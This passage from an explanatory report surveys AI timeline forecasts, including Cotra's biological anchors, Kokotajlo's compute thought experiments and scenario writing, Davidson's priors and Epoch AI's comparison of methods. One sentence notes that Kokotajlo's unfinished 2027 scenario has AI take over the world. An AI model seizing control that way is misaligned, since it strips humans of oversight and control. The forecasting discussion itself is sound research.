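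GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, a modest form of meta-learning, gave some support to the shorter horizons. Cotra discounted this because people already know how to do the tasks involved and can finish them in under a minute. That description of GPT-3 was fair, but the model had still acquired the ability without any long-horizon training.

### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

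The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra thought this figure was too low, because it is only about three times the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 had already received about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and babies may be born with some knowledge of faces, language and physics that a network has to learn. In an earlier comparison, human inventions were also 1,000 to 100,000 times as costly to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She multiplied the figure by 1,000, a factor she described as somewhat arbitrary, and got 10²⁷ FLOP.

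Cotra then adjusted her estimates to account for the fact that no company had yet trained a transformative model. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have done so, since AlphaStar had used about that much for around $1 million. She therefore ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10 per cent from the short-horizon anchor and hardly affected the others. The correction assumes that companies recognise good investments. Branwen and Jones argued in the same year that the large laboratories had overlooked such an opportunity, and if they were right, Cotra's correction was too strong.

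For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-sized model and the long horizon but changed the number of parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and evolution produced the brain by searching through genomes rather than setting each synapse separately. If researchers could search in a similarly compact way, the model would need only about 750 million parameters and far less data. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median estimate of training compute is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

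Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a network, because each parameter would have to control millions of operations, compared with at most about a hundred in ordinary networks. The video-game test also counts against this anchor. Under the anchor's assumptions, a model that learns new games quickly would have cost only two or three million dollars to train, but nobody had produced one. She kept the anchor mainly as a rough guide to how much of an ordinary network's training would need a long horizon.

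The evolution anchor covers the computation in the brains of all animals since neurons first appeared, about 600 million years or 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

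This estimate is the crudest of the six, and Cotra spent the least time on it. She believed researchers could improve on evolution fairly easily, by using smaller populations or testing for intelligence more directly, which would lower the figure. But she had also left out whatever came before true neurons and any computation inside cells that a simulation would have to reproduce, which would raise it. She treated the two effects as offsetting each other and kept 10⁴¹.

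### The weights

| Anchor | Taken from nature | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in 32 years of one brain | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain's computing power | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's computing power and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain's computing power | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain's computing power | 10³⁸ | 15% |
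| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | – | Higher than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor gives roughly the right requirement. The table follows the text of Cotra's draft. Epoch AI's summary has somewhat different medians and lists weights of 15 per cent for the short horizon and 20 per cent for the long one.

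She chose the weights by starting with the anchor that required the most compute and working down. She thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the compute used by evolution, or less, would be enough, because networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with a minute fraction of that amount. By her figures, AlphaStar used less compute in total than evolution did in a second. She then put an 80 per cent chance on the long-horizon requirement or less being enough, since that anchor already combined a model larger than the brain with cautious assumptions about everything else. Finally, she divided the 80 per cent according to how likely she thought researchers were to find ways to shorten the horizon.

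These weights are personal judgements, and Cotra acknowledged how much they could reasonably vary. She thought someone could defend putting 25 per cent, instead of her 10, on requirements above the evolution anchor. She also thought someone might put only about a third on the long-horizon requirement or anything lower, compared with her 80 per cent. The median of her own distribution falls within the medium-horizon anchor, because the three anchors with lower requirements total 35 per cent and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65. If only a third of the probability covered everything up to the long-horizon requirement, the median requirement would be above 10³⁸ FLOP, and the median date would be well over a decade later.

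### Prices, budgets and algorithms

At 2020 prices of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, meeting the medium-horizon requirement would cost $300,000 trillion, about 15,000 times the annual output of the United States. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers by Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, puts the cost at roughly a million trillion dollars. Three trends have to close the gap between this cost and what a developer could spend. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes much of Cotra's reasoning about them.

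Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. Progress had been slower between 2008 and 2018, but the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of technology. She also expected a one-off sixfold gain as companies designed chips specifically for deep learning. She assumed progress would level off at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, 2.5 million times the 2025 figure. She considered the forecast reasonably solid until about 2040 and murky after that. Of all her numbers, she thought these were the most likely to contain mistakes that an expert could already have pointed out, because she had not read the chip industry's own forecasts or interviewed anyone about them.

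**Spending.** Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months from AlphaStar's $1 million. She expected it to double about every two years after that, reaching roughly $100 billion by 2040. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and she thought a company of their size could borrow another $100–500 billion for a project this valuable. She divided that total to estimate spending on the final training run, because salaries, data and preliminary experiments would make the whole project cost two to ten times as much. She capped spending on the run at 1 per cent of the output of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow 3 per cent a year. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 per cent of a year's US output, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme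 about 3.6 per cent over its four peak years.

Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, lengthening their 16-month halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Researchers can't aim directly at a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, or measure their progress towards it, as they can with a benchmark like ImageNet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She capped the total gain at between one and five orders of magnitude. Anchors with low requirements got the smaller gains because she reasoned that if the algorithms of 2020 were already nearly good enough, there was less left to improve.

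Cotra admitted that of the four main parts of her model she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". She explained why she used a slower rate than the measured one but gave no method for deciding how much slower, so the rate is little more than a guess. The guess has a large effect. Over 25 years, halving every three years cuts the requirement about 320-fold, while halving every 16 months would cut it more than 400,000-fold if there were no cap.

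### From compute to a probability for each year

The table applies these trends to the medium-horizon anchor, with a halving time of three years. Each trend continues at a constant rate until it reaches its ceiling, whereas Cotra's curves flatten more gradually.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget for one run | Affordable compute (FLOP) | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10³⁴ |
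| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.0 × 10³³ |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 9.4 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $420 billion | 4.3 × 10³¹ | 3.0 × 10³² |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $490 billion | 2.0 × 10³² | 9.3 × 10³¹ |

In the report's forecast, affordable compute exceeds the requirement in about 2049. By then, a dollar buys about 2,800 times as much compute as in 2020, better algorithms have cut the requirement about 230-fold, and a single training run costs around $470 billion. Spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042 and then grows only as fast as the economy, so later progress depends almost entirely on better chips and algorithms.

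The same arithmetic puts the lifetime anchor's median at about 2029, the short horizon's at 2037, the genome's at 2044, the long horizon's at 2064 and evolution's at 2077. Flattening curves would delay the long-horizon and evolution dates the most.

These are only the medians of very wide distributions. To get a probability for a given year, Cotra took the compute that would be affordable that year and estimated, for each anchor, how likely it was to be enough. She multiplied each probability by the anchor's weight and added the results. In 2049, for example, the medium-horizon anchor has an even chance of being affordable, so it contributes 15 percentage points, half of its 30 per cent weight. The three anchors with lower requirements contribute most of their combined 35 points, while the long-horizon and evolution anchors add a little from the low ends of their ranges. The final 10 per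 cent covers the possibility that even the compute of evolution would not be enough, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

Hadshar gives the totals as about 8 per cent by 2030, 46 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The probability reaches one half in 2052. Cotra thought the model was probably too optimistic about the near future, when there would be little time to solve unexpected problems, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers might have found more efficient routes. She guessed that the two errors roughly cancelled out around the median, and rounded the median to 2050.

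She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. In the conservative version, for example, the largest training run of 2025 costs $300 million instead of $1 billion. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 2 per cent in the conservative version, 18 per cent in the best guess and 45 per cent in the aggressive one. Cotra considered 2040 the earliest median that someone could plausibly defend and 2080 the latest. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

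In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036, and Open Philanthropy made grants on that basis. Cotra told Filan that the main threshold for the organisation's decisions was a probability in the tens of per cent within 10 to 20 years, because it could then fund work on the companies and types of model that already existed. Without a plausible case for transformative AI in the next 30 years, it would have looked more at slow investments such as educating high-school students. Cotra's best guess for 2036 exceeded 10 per cent but her conservative estimate did not, so the report supported the existing strategy, though not conclusively.

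### Which inputs move the date most?

Horizon length has the largest effect on the forecast. Someone who accepted all of Cotra's other inputs would get a median of about 2037 if they were certain of the short-horizon anchor, and about 2064 if they were certain of the long-horizon anchor. Two people holding these views would disagree mainly about whether a model can learn to plan and acquire new skills from feedback that arrives within minutes.

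In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) answered questions about hardware prices, training costs and algorithms. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left her compute requirements unchanged. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the median date moved to around 2090. Spending made the most difference, because the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. They also expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra expected them to halve every 2.5 years.

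The two sets of inputs aren't strictly comparable. The tournament's question was about the retail price of chips, for example, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters' spending estimate also soon proved too low. Hadshar noted in July 2023 that at least one training run had already cost more than they expected for the end of 2024. Many of them had multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Cotra had asked what a rich company would be willing to pay for a technology worth trillions of dollars, which was the better question if AI kept improving.

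## What other methods were used to estimate the years remaining?

Cotra's model came with a spreadsheet in which readers could replace her inputs with their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, then studying timelines at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, used it to find out which of his disagreements with her affected the forecast. Some had little effect. Assuming that hardware would keep improving at the pace of Moore's law moved her median only from about 2050 to 2045. Her estimate of how much compute would be enough mattered far more, so he looked for a way to argue about it directly.

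### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) asks how likely it is that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020 if every computer had become 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. In this scenario, researchers have only the ideas they had in reality, but projects such as AlphaStar and GPT-3 use about 10³⁵ FLOP instead of about 10²³.

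The answer is the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough with the methods of 2020, which a reader can enter directly into Cotra's model. Kokotajlo's estimate was 90 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for Cotra, a figure he read off one of her charts with a ruler.

He supported it by describing five systems that researchers could build with that much compute. One of them, Amp(GPT-7), starts with a transformer of 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on 10¹⁷ pieces of text, audio and video. Training it takes 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP by the usual formula of 6 × parameters × data. People then write a large library of instructions for it, such as "break this vague question into concrete ones", and combine them into what Kokotajlo called a bureaucracy. Some calls to the model divide up a task, others do the parts, and others assemble the results. To check an article, for example, a bureaucracy would extract each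 factual claim, write a search query for it and compare the claim with the search results. Finally, researchers set up 50,000 different bureaucracies, let each make 100 million calls, copy and vary the best ones, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

Kokotajlo estimated that the last stage would take 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP. He had assumed six operations per parameter, the figure for training, but a commenter pointed out that running a model takes only two, which reduces the estimate to 5 × 10³⁴. Kokotajlo had also counted each call as a single token, though most calls would need many. At 1,000 tokens a call, the search would take 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, 500 times the whole compute budget, so the researchers would have to run a much smaller search.

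The other four systems use the compute differently:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain and trained on 30,000 video games, with text and video prediction added.
- Crystal Nights repeats evolution in a simulated world. Cotra had put the cost of evolution at 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the researchers must be a million times more efficient, for example by starting with large-brained animals and rewarding them for solving puzzles.
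- Skunkworks designs machines by testing millions of variations in detailed simulations. NASA had already flown antennas designed by a small search of this kind.
- Neuromorph simulates a roughly brain-like network of neurons for a year, then varies the design and tries again, 10 billion times in all.

### What readers objected to

One reviewer liked the reversal of the usual question, in which forecasters choose a technology and ask how much compute it needs. Asking it that way can hide an easier way to get the same result. The reviewer was less impressed by the examples, because they described each system's inputs but left readers to imagine its outputs. Researchers could also have run a small version of Amp with GPT-3, and nobody had shown that it did anything remarkable. Kokotajlo replied that he had been short of space and had hoped readers would criticize particular designs. He was also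 reluctant to argue too persuasively for a design that might be dangerous.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticized one of the designs, Neuromorph. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so running 10,000 simulated worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost $3. Shah asked why nobody had produced a convincing worm if Neuromorph could produce intelligence. Kokotajlo suspected that worms were harder to simulate per neuron, since their genes can specify all 302 neurons individually, while human genes can only set general rules for billions of neurons. Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. Neither had studied the research on worms, so the exchange didn't settle much. But Shah's broader point applies to all five designs. A sketch leaves out details that researchers discover only when they try to build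 the design, and searching through every possibility could exhaust even this budget.

Nearly everyone who answered a poll attached to the post agreed with Kokotajlo. This is weak support because the respondents were self-selected, and he soon met people whose answers were below 80 per cent. He lowered his own to about 80 per cent. He thought the scaling laws might stop holding, or that transformative tasks might really need training on long horizons.

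### From 80 per cent to a date

Kokotajlo raised Cotra's probability below 10³⁵ FLOP from 50 to 80 per cent by multiplying all of it by 1.6. This brings her median forward by about ten years, to a little after 2040, the year in which her unadjusted model gives about 31 per cent. With his original figure of 90 per cent, the median would be the year in which her unadjusted model gives 28 per cent, which is only slightly earlier.

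This probably understates the disagreement. Stretching Cotra's distribution keeps its shape up to 10³⁵ FLOP and then makes it drop suddenly. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that 10³⁵ is enough would more plausibly expect much smaller amounts to be enough too. Joseph Carlsmith, for example, gave a 65 per cent chance that 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute would be enough, and a 25 per cent chance that six would. Kokotajlo guessed that this implied an even chance for about ten. With that estimate as an input, a later model of AI progress gave an even chance of a "singularity" by 2033.

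Another commenter, Abram Demski, asked how quickly compute would grow by that many orders of magnitude. At the historical pace of about two a decade, 12 would take 60 years. Kokotajlo replied that this was a separate question, but he was confident that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 if six were enough, and thought it probably would if eight were. This assumes faster growth than Cotra's forecast. Her trends for the medium-horizon anchor add only about five orders of magnitude to GPT-3's compute by 2030, from bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms combined.

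### Does the brain's complexity show that AI is far off?

When Kokotajlo asked why a trillion times more compute might not be enough, Shah pointed to Cotra's argument that people rarely design things as well as evolution does. Kokotajlo had discussed related arguments in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021). People often infer that AI is far off because the brain is complicated, efficient and poorly understood. He thought these traits were almost no evidence for that conclusion, because evolution produces complicated and efficient designs even where a crude one would do. Real brains would look just as they do now even if a simple network ten times their size were enough for transformative AI.

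Kokotajlo's main example was flight. In the nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things engineers didn't understand about birds, such as how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing. Kokotajlo guessed that an engine's power-to-weight ratio had mattered more than any of these, and had an assistant collect the data. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. By analogy, researchers might work out the remaining details of AI within a few years of being able to train a network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime.

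The negative half of this argument is stronger. Anyone who appeals to some feature of the brain has to show that transformative AI requires it and that researchers won't soon reproduce it or find a substitute. Cotra at least tries to do this with the argument from the inefficiency of learning.

The positive half of the argument rests on one favourable case, flight. One reader suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample, since physicists have long known which temperatures and pressures matter but have still struggled to build a power station. Another pointed out that flight evolved several times, in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs, but human-level intelligence only once. To illustrate how spare power makes design easy, Kokotajlo described a crude helicopter that would keep itself upright because its weight hung below the rotors. Readers told him that it wouldn't, and he accepted the correction.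 He had himself called the comparison with flight only weak evidence.

### Davidson's estimate from decades of failure

Davidson asked when someone should expect AGI if they knew only that people had been trying to build it since 1956, how much effort had gone into it, and that nobody had yet succeeded. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do and how researchers might improve them.

He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the outset that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 0.80, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

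This is too high, because the same assumptions imply that in 1956 there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the starting assumption with one that users can choose. His rule for the chance of success in the next trial is

1 ÷ (N + n/v),

where 1/N is the chance of success in the first trial and n is the number of failures so far. The remaining term, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. A higher value means that failures change it less. Davidson usually set v to 1, which means that if the first-year chance is 1/N, there is an even chance of success within about N years.

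If the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance by less than a fifth, to 1/364. The chance of failing for another 16 years is then 363/379, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 4 per cent. Past failures alone therefore can't justify a very low probability for 2036. A forecaster who gives one must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take centuries.

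### Choosing a first-year chance

Almost everything depends on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimated by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals.

| Comparison | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
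| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the comparison he trusted most, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, which had taken a median of 75 years. These were all successes, so he lowered the cautious estimate to allow for fields that had failed. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak. He favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

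Counting calendar years also ignores how much faster the field was growing by 2020. Davidson tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in either the total work done by AI researchers or the compute used for the largest systems. Both were rising quickly, so the next 16 years would contain many more trials than a count of calendar years would give. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 per cent to 8 per cent using researchers' work and 15 per cent using compute. He gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30 per cent, put the remaining 10 per cent on AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. This produced a chance of 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent for 2036.

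Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes Davidson's framework as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Grokking* called the framework useless, because AI research never had a clear-cut first trial whose chance of success could help estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection by testing models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that early success is nearly impossible. After a few decades, the yearly chances in these models came within a factor of two of his own. But the models also assume that nobody knows how many steps remain, so the agreement isn't very surprising.

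The more serious limitation, which Davidson chose, is that GPT-3 could affect his estimate only as an increase in compute. It would have had the same effect if it had produced gibberish. He presented the result as a starting point that anyone with evidence about how close AGI was should revise. Used that way, it is a sensible check on claims that AGI in the next few decades would be almost unthinkable, but it provides very little evidence about whether AGI is more likely to arrive in 2030 than in 2060.

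### A history of the next five years

On 6 August 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a forecast written as a year-by-year story. He wrote the most plausible version of 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, then did the same for 2023 and each later year. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending first and arranging events to reach it, which is a common fault in stories about the future.

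In the story, large companies replace GPT-3 in 2022 with models that also handle images, and people enjoy talking to chatbots but find them unreliable. By 2023 the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and investors are wildly excited. The excitement fades in 2024. No one trains anything much larger, the United States and China fight over chips, and political campaigns use AI for propaganda. In 2025, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts, and developers focus more on letting models work longer before answering than on making them bigger. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, and the internet has split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, but world economic growth has not sped up.

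Kokotajlo adapted Cotra's forecasts of falling compute costs for the story, but the story is easier to test than a median date. A median of 2050 is compatible with almost anything happening in 2023, whereas readers could start checking the story's claims within months. Scott Alexander did so in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and thought most of them had held up.

Writing a forecast in this detail also tests whether it is consistent. Kokotajlo's models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and get no bigger in 2024, yet by 2025 they have "trillions", and he doesn't explain the jump. He told Collier (2026) in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he asked some questions only because he had reached that point in the story, such as what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings once millions of users kept asking.

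Readers can also notice from a story that their own beliefs conflict. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2029 when he wrote his, and in his unfinished chapter for 2027, AI takes over the world. He later complained that many readers who expected AGI to be more than 20 years away had found the published chapters plausible. He thought the AI in his 2026 chapter already had early forms of the abilities needed to speed up AI research. A reader who accepts the story up to 2026 but still expects AGI in the 2040s has to explain what would delay AGI that long.

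A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Twenty independent predictions that are each 80 per cent likely have about a 1 per cent chance of all coming true. The story also gives few probabilities, so nobody can score it like an ordinary forecast, and readers who remember its correct predictions can easily excuse the wrong ones. Kokotajlo told Collier that scenarios complement ordinary forecasting and don't replace it.

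### How Epoch AI weighed the methods

In a 2023 literature review, Epoch AI collected the main quantitative forecasts and asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each one. They rated explicit models separately from forecasts that people made by judgement. Besides Cotra's and Davidson's models, the review covers three others. One combines a count of past AI discoveries with a guess at how many more AGI needs. Another estimates when scanners, computers and neuroscience will be good enough to copy a human brain. The third uses the economy's growth between past great transformations to estimate how much it will grow before the next one.

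| Forecast | Probability by 2050 | Median year | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 47% | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | 11% | After 2100 | 28% |
| Economic transformations | 8% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Counting discoveries | 8% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Copying a brain | 25% | 2064 | 3% |
| All models, weighted | 27% | 2089 | – |
| All judgements, weighted | 57% | 2045 | – |

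The combined model date depends heavily on whose weights are used. One staff member gave Cotra's model 83 per cent, while another gave it 14 per cent and spread most of the rest over Davidson's model and the model of economic transformations. Averaging the models' probabilities gives about a 41 per cent chance by 2050 with the first set of weights and 16 per cent with the second. The eight people had read the same reports, so the gap reflects differences in how much they trusted detailed arguments about AI compared with general historical patterns.

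Of the judgement-based forecasts, the staff gave the most weight, 40 per cent, to the one from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records. The forecasting site Metaculus got 23 per cent, Cotra's personal forecast 17, Karnofsky's 12 and a survey of AI researchers 8. The combined judgement-based forecast gave a date 44 years earlier than the combined models did. Epoch AI thought the forecasters were probably relying on recent progress in machine learning, which models like Davidson's leave out by design.

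The gap is hard to interpret, because the forecasts don't all predict the same event and the judgements are not independent of the models. Cotra contributed both a model and a judgement, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the table. The selection also favoured later dates in at least one case, because the review left out Kokotajlo's forecast under its rule of including only forecasts that their authors had explained in detail and that were easy to express as probabilities.

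## What years did forecasters name, and what changed their minds?

Between 2020 and 2022, many forecasters who had published a date for AGI or TAI moved it earlier. Some were reacting to new models. Others had found errors in their own assumptions or changed their minds about what counted as transformative.

### Irpan's revision of 2020

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher interested in robotics, defines AGI in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020) as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95 per cent or more of economically valuable work. In 2015 he gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2045, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. In August 2020 he moved the 10 per cent date to 2035 and the 50 per cent date to 2045, and kept the 90 per cent date at 2070.

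Irpan revised his forecast partly to correct the old one, which put 40 percentage points of probability into five years and spread the next 40 over twenty. He now found that absurdly skewed. He also widened the range because machine learning had surprised him more often than he expected, and not always pleasantly.

His other reasons concerned data, tools and compute. He had expected a shortage of labelled data to slow progress, because people have to write the labels. By his reading of the scaling papers, a model ten times as large would need between 4 and 50 times as much data. But GPT-3 had learned from unlabelled web text, which made the problem look less serious. He also thought he had wrongly assumed that future research tools would be as clumsy as existing ones. Small improvements to tools multiply, so ten gains of 26 per cent produce a tenfold gain. Finally, he raised the share of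 progress he credited to compute from 50 to 65 per cent. This moved his date earlier because consumers worldwide pay for faster hardware, while new ideas depend on a much smaller community of researchers.

Irpan had changed his dates before people began experimenting with GPT-3, though he wrote about the change because of the model. He admitted that he chose the exact years by gut feeling. He disliked forecasts that extend Moore's law until it reaches an estimate of the brain's computing power. Cotra used a much more elaborate version of that method that summer, yet her median was only five years from his.

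### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. In 2020 she had given it about a 15 per cent chance by 2036, slightly below the 18 per cent her model produced.

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that the model would not need to do as much as she had assumed. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If the field needs another ten years to build an AI scientist, automation that makes the field ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. A model that automates one field should also be smaller than one that automates all of them.

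The lower bar also weakened Cotra's case for long horizons. A model that writes code doesn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, because programmers have left huge amounts of code to train on, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program. Cotra therefore gave more weight to short horizons, and added an anchor for a language model enlarged to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second instead of 32. She based this change on argument rather than experiments, as she had seen little evidence that models could learn to learn with less compute than she had assumed.

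Events in those two years changed her forecast less. Deep learning had not stalled, as it could have, which made her modestly more confident. Scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She also corrected her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. In her 2020 model, that correction makes the medium-horizon date about four years earlier.

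Chinchilla's finding about data had the opposite effect on Cotra's forecast, moving it later by a similar amount. One reader was baffled that a better training recipe could delay anything, since developers could still use the old one. The forecast moved later because Cotra had fixed the size of her model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. The reader's suspicion was still reasonable, because if a discovery that helps developers moves a forecast later, the forecast depends heavily on its choice of anchor.

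Other readers noticed that Cotra's new probabilities rise by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but by only 1 point a year in the 2040s. She replied that spending could not keep growing so quickly, and that the yearly chance should fall when that growth slowed. This explains a decline, but not such a sharp one at 2040. She expected her numbers to be volatile, and they are best read as rough estimates.

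### Nordby, Barnett and Kokotajlo

The forecast of Ross Nordby, a programmer specialising in physics for video games (Chace, *Ross Nordby*), moved much further. In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, from September 2022, he recalled that in 2008 he would have guessed the 2080s or 2090 for AGI. DeepMind's victory at Go brought his estimate forward to about 2050, and by 2022 his median was about 2030.

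Nordby was struck by how simple GPT-3 was. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so some numbers are too large for it to divide in one step, however long it is trained. Yet GPT-3 wrote working code and kept track of a character's mistakes in dialogue. Nordby inferred that much of what people call intelligence needs simpler algorithms than he had supposed. He read Chinchilla as good news for progress, because researchers had neglected data while larger models were still bringing improvements and would now start working on it. He also pointed to Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, which had grown 25-fold in six years to $3.8 billion. His argument about GPT-3 is a good reason to distrust a confident late date, but a weaker reason to forecast 2030, since the abilities GPT-3 lacked might have been the difficult ones.

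In early 2022, Matthew Barnett offered to bet against people with short timelines. That December, his *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) gave a median of 2047 and a most likely year of about 2035 for world output growing by more than 30 per cent in a year. He had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake ruins every later step, but using ChatGPT persuaded him that this was a weaker barrier than he had thought. ChatGPT showed him what GPT-3 could already do, because he had never been good at writing prompts for the older model, but he did not consider ChatGPT a great advance.

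Barnett also changed his mind because a model he had built gave a median of 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He now took seriously the possibility that companies would spend $10–100 billion on training, and he cut his estimate of the regulatory delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. He had noticed almost everyone else moving to earlier dates, and gave that some weight even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. His median accounted for possible coordinated delays and unrelated catastrophes, and for a 15 per cent chance that his overall view was wrong. Without those, he would have bet weakly on a date before 2039.

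Some forecasters changed their estimates after models improved on mathematics tests. One started from Cotra's report, shifted to a later date because of worries about data, and returned to about 2050 in 2022 after models did far better than expected on MATH, a set of competition problems. Kokotajlo recalled that putting his own inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet had given him a median of about 2030. A critic asked why anyone should trust a model that yields 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in. Kokotajlo answered that his intuition had not come first, and that working through the inputs had changed it.

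### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus, where users earn points for accurate forecasts, had two popular questions about general AI, which Alexander calls "Easy" and "Hard" in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). The easy one requires a single system that can pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The hard one requires a system that can give expert answers on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. In both, the system must also pass a Turing test.

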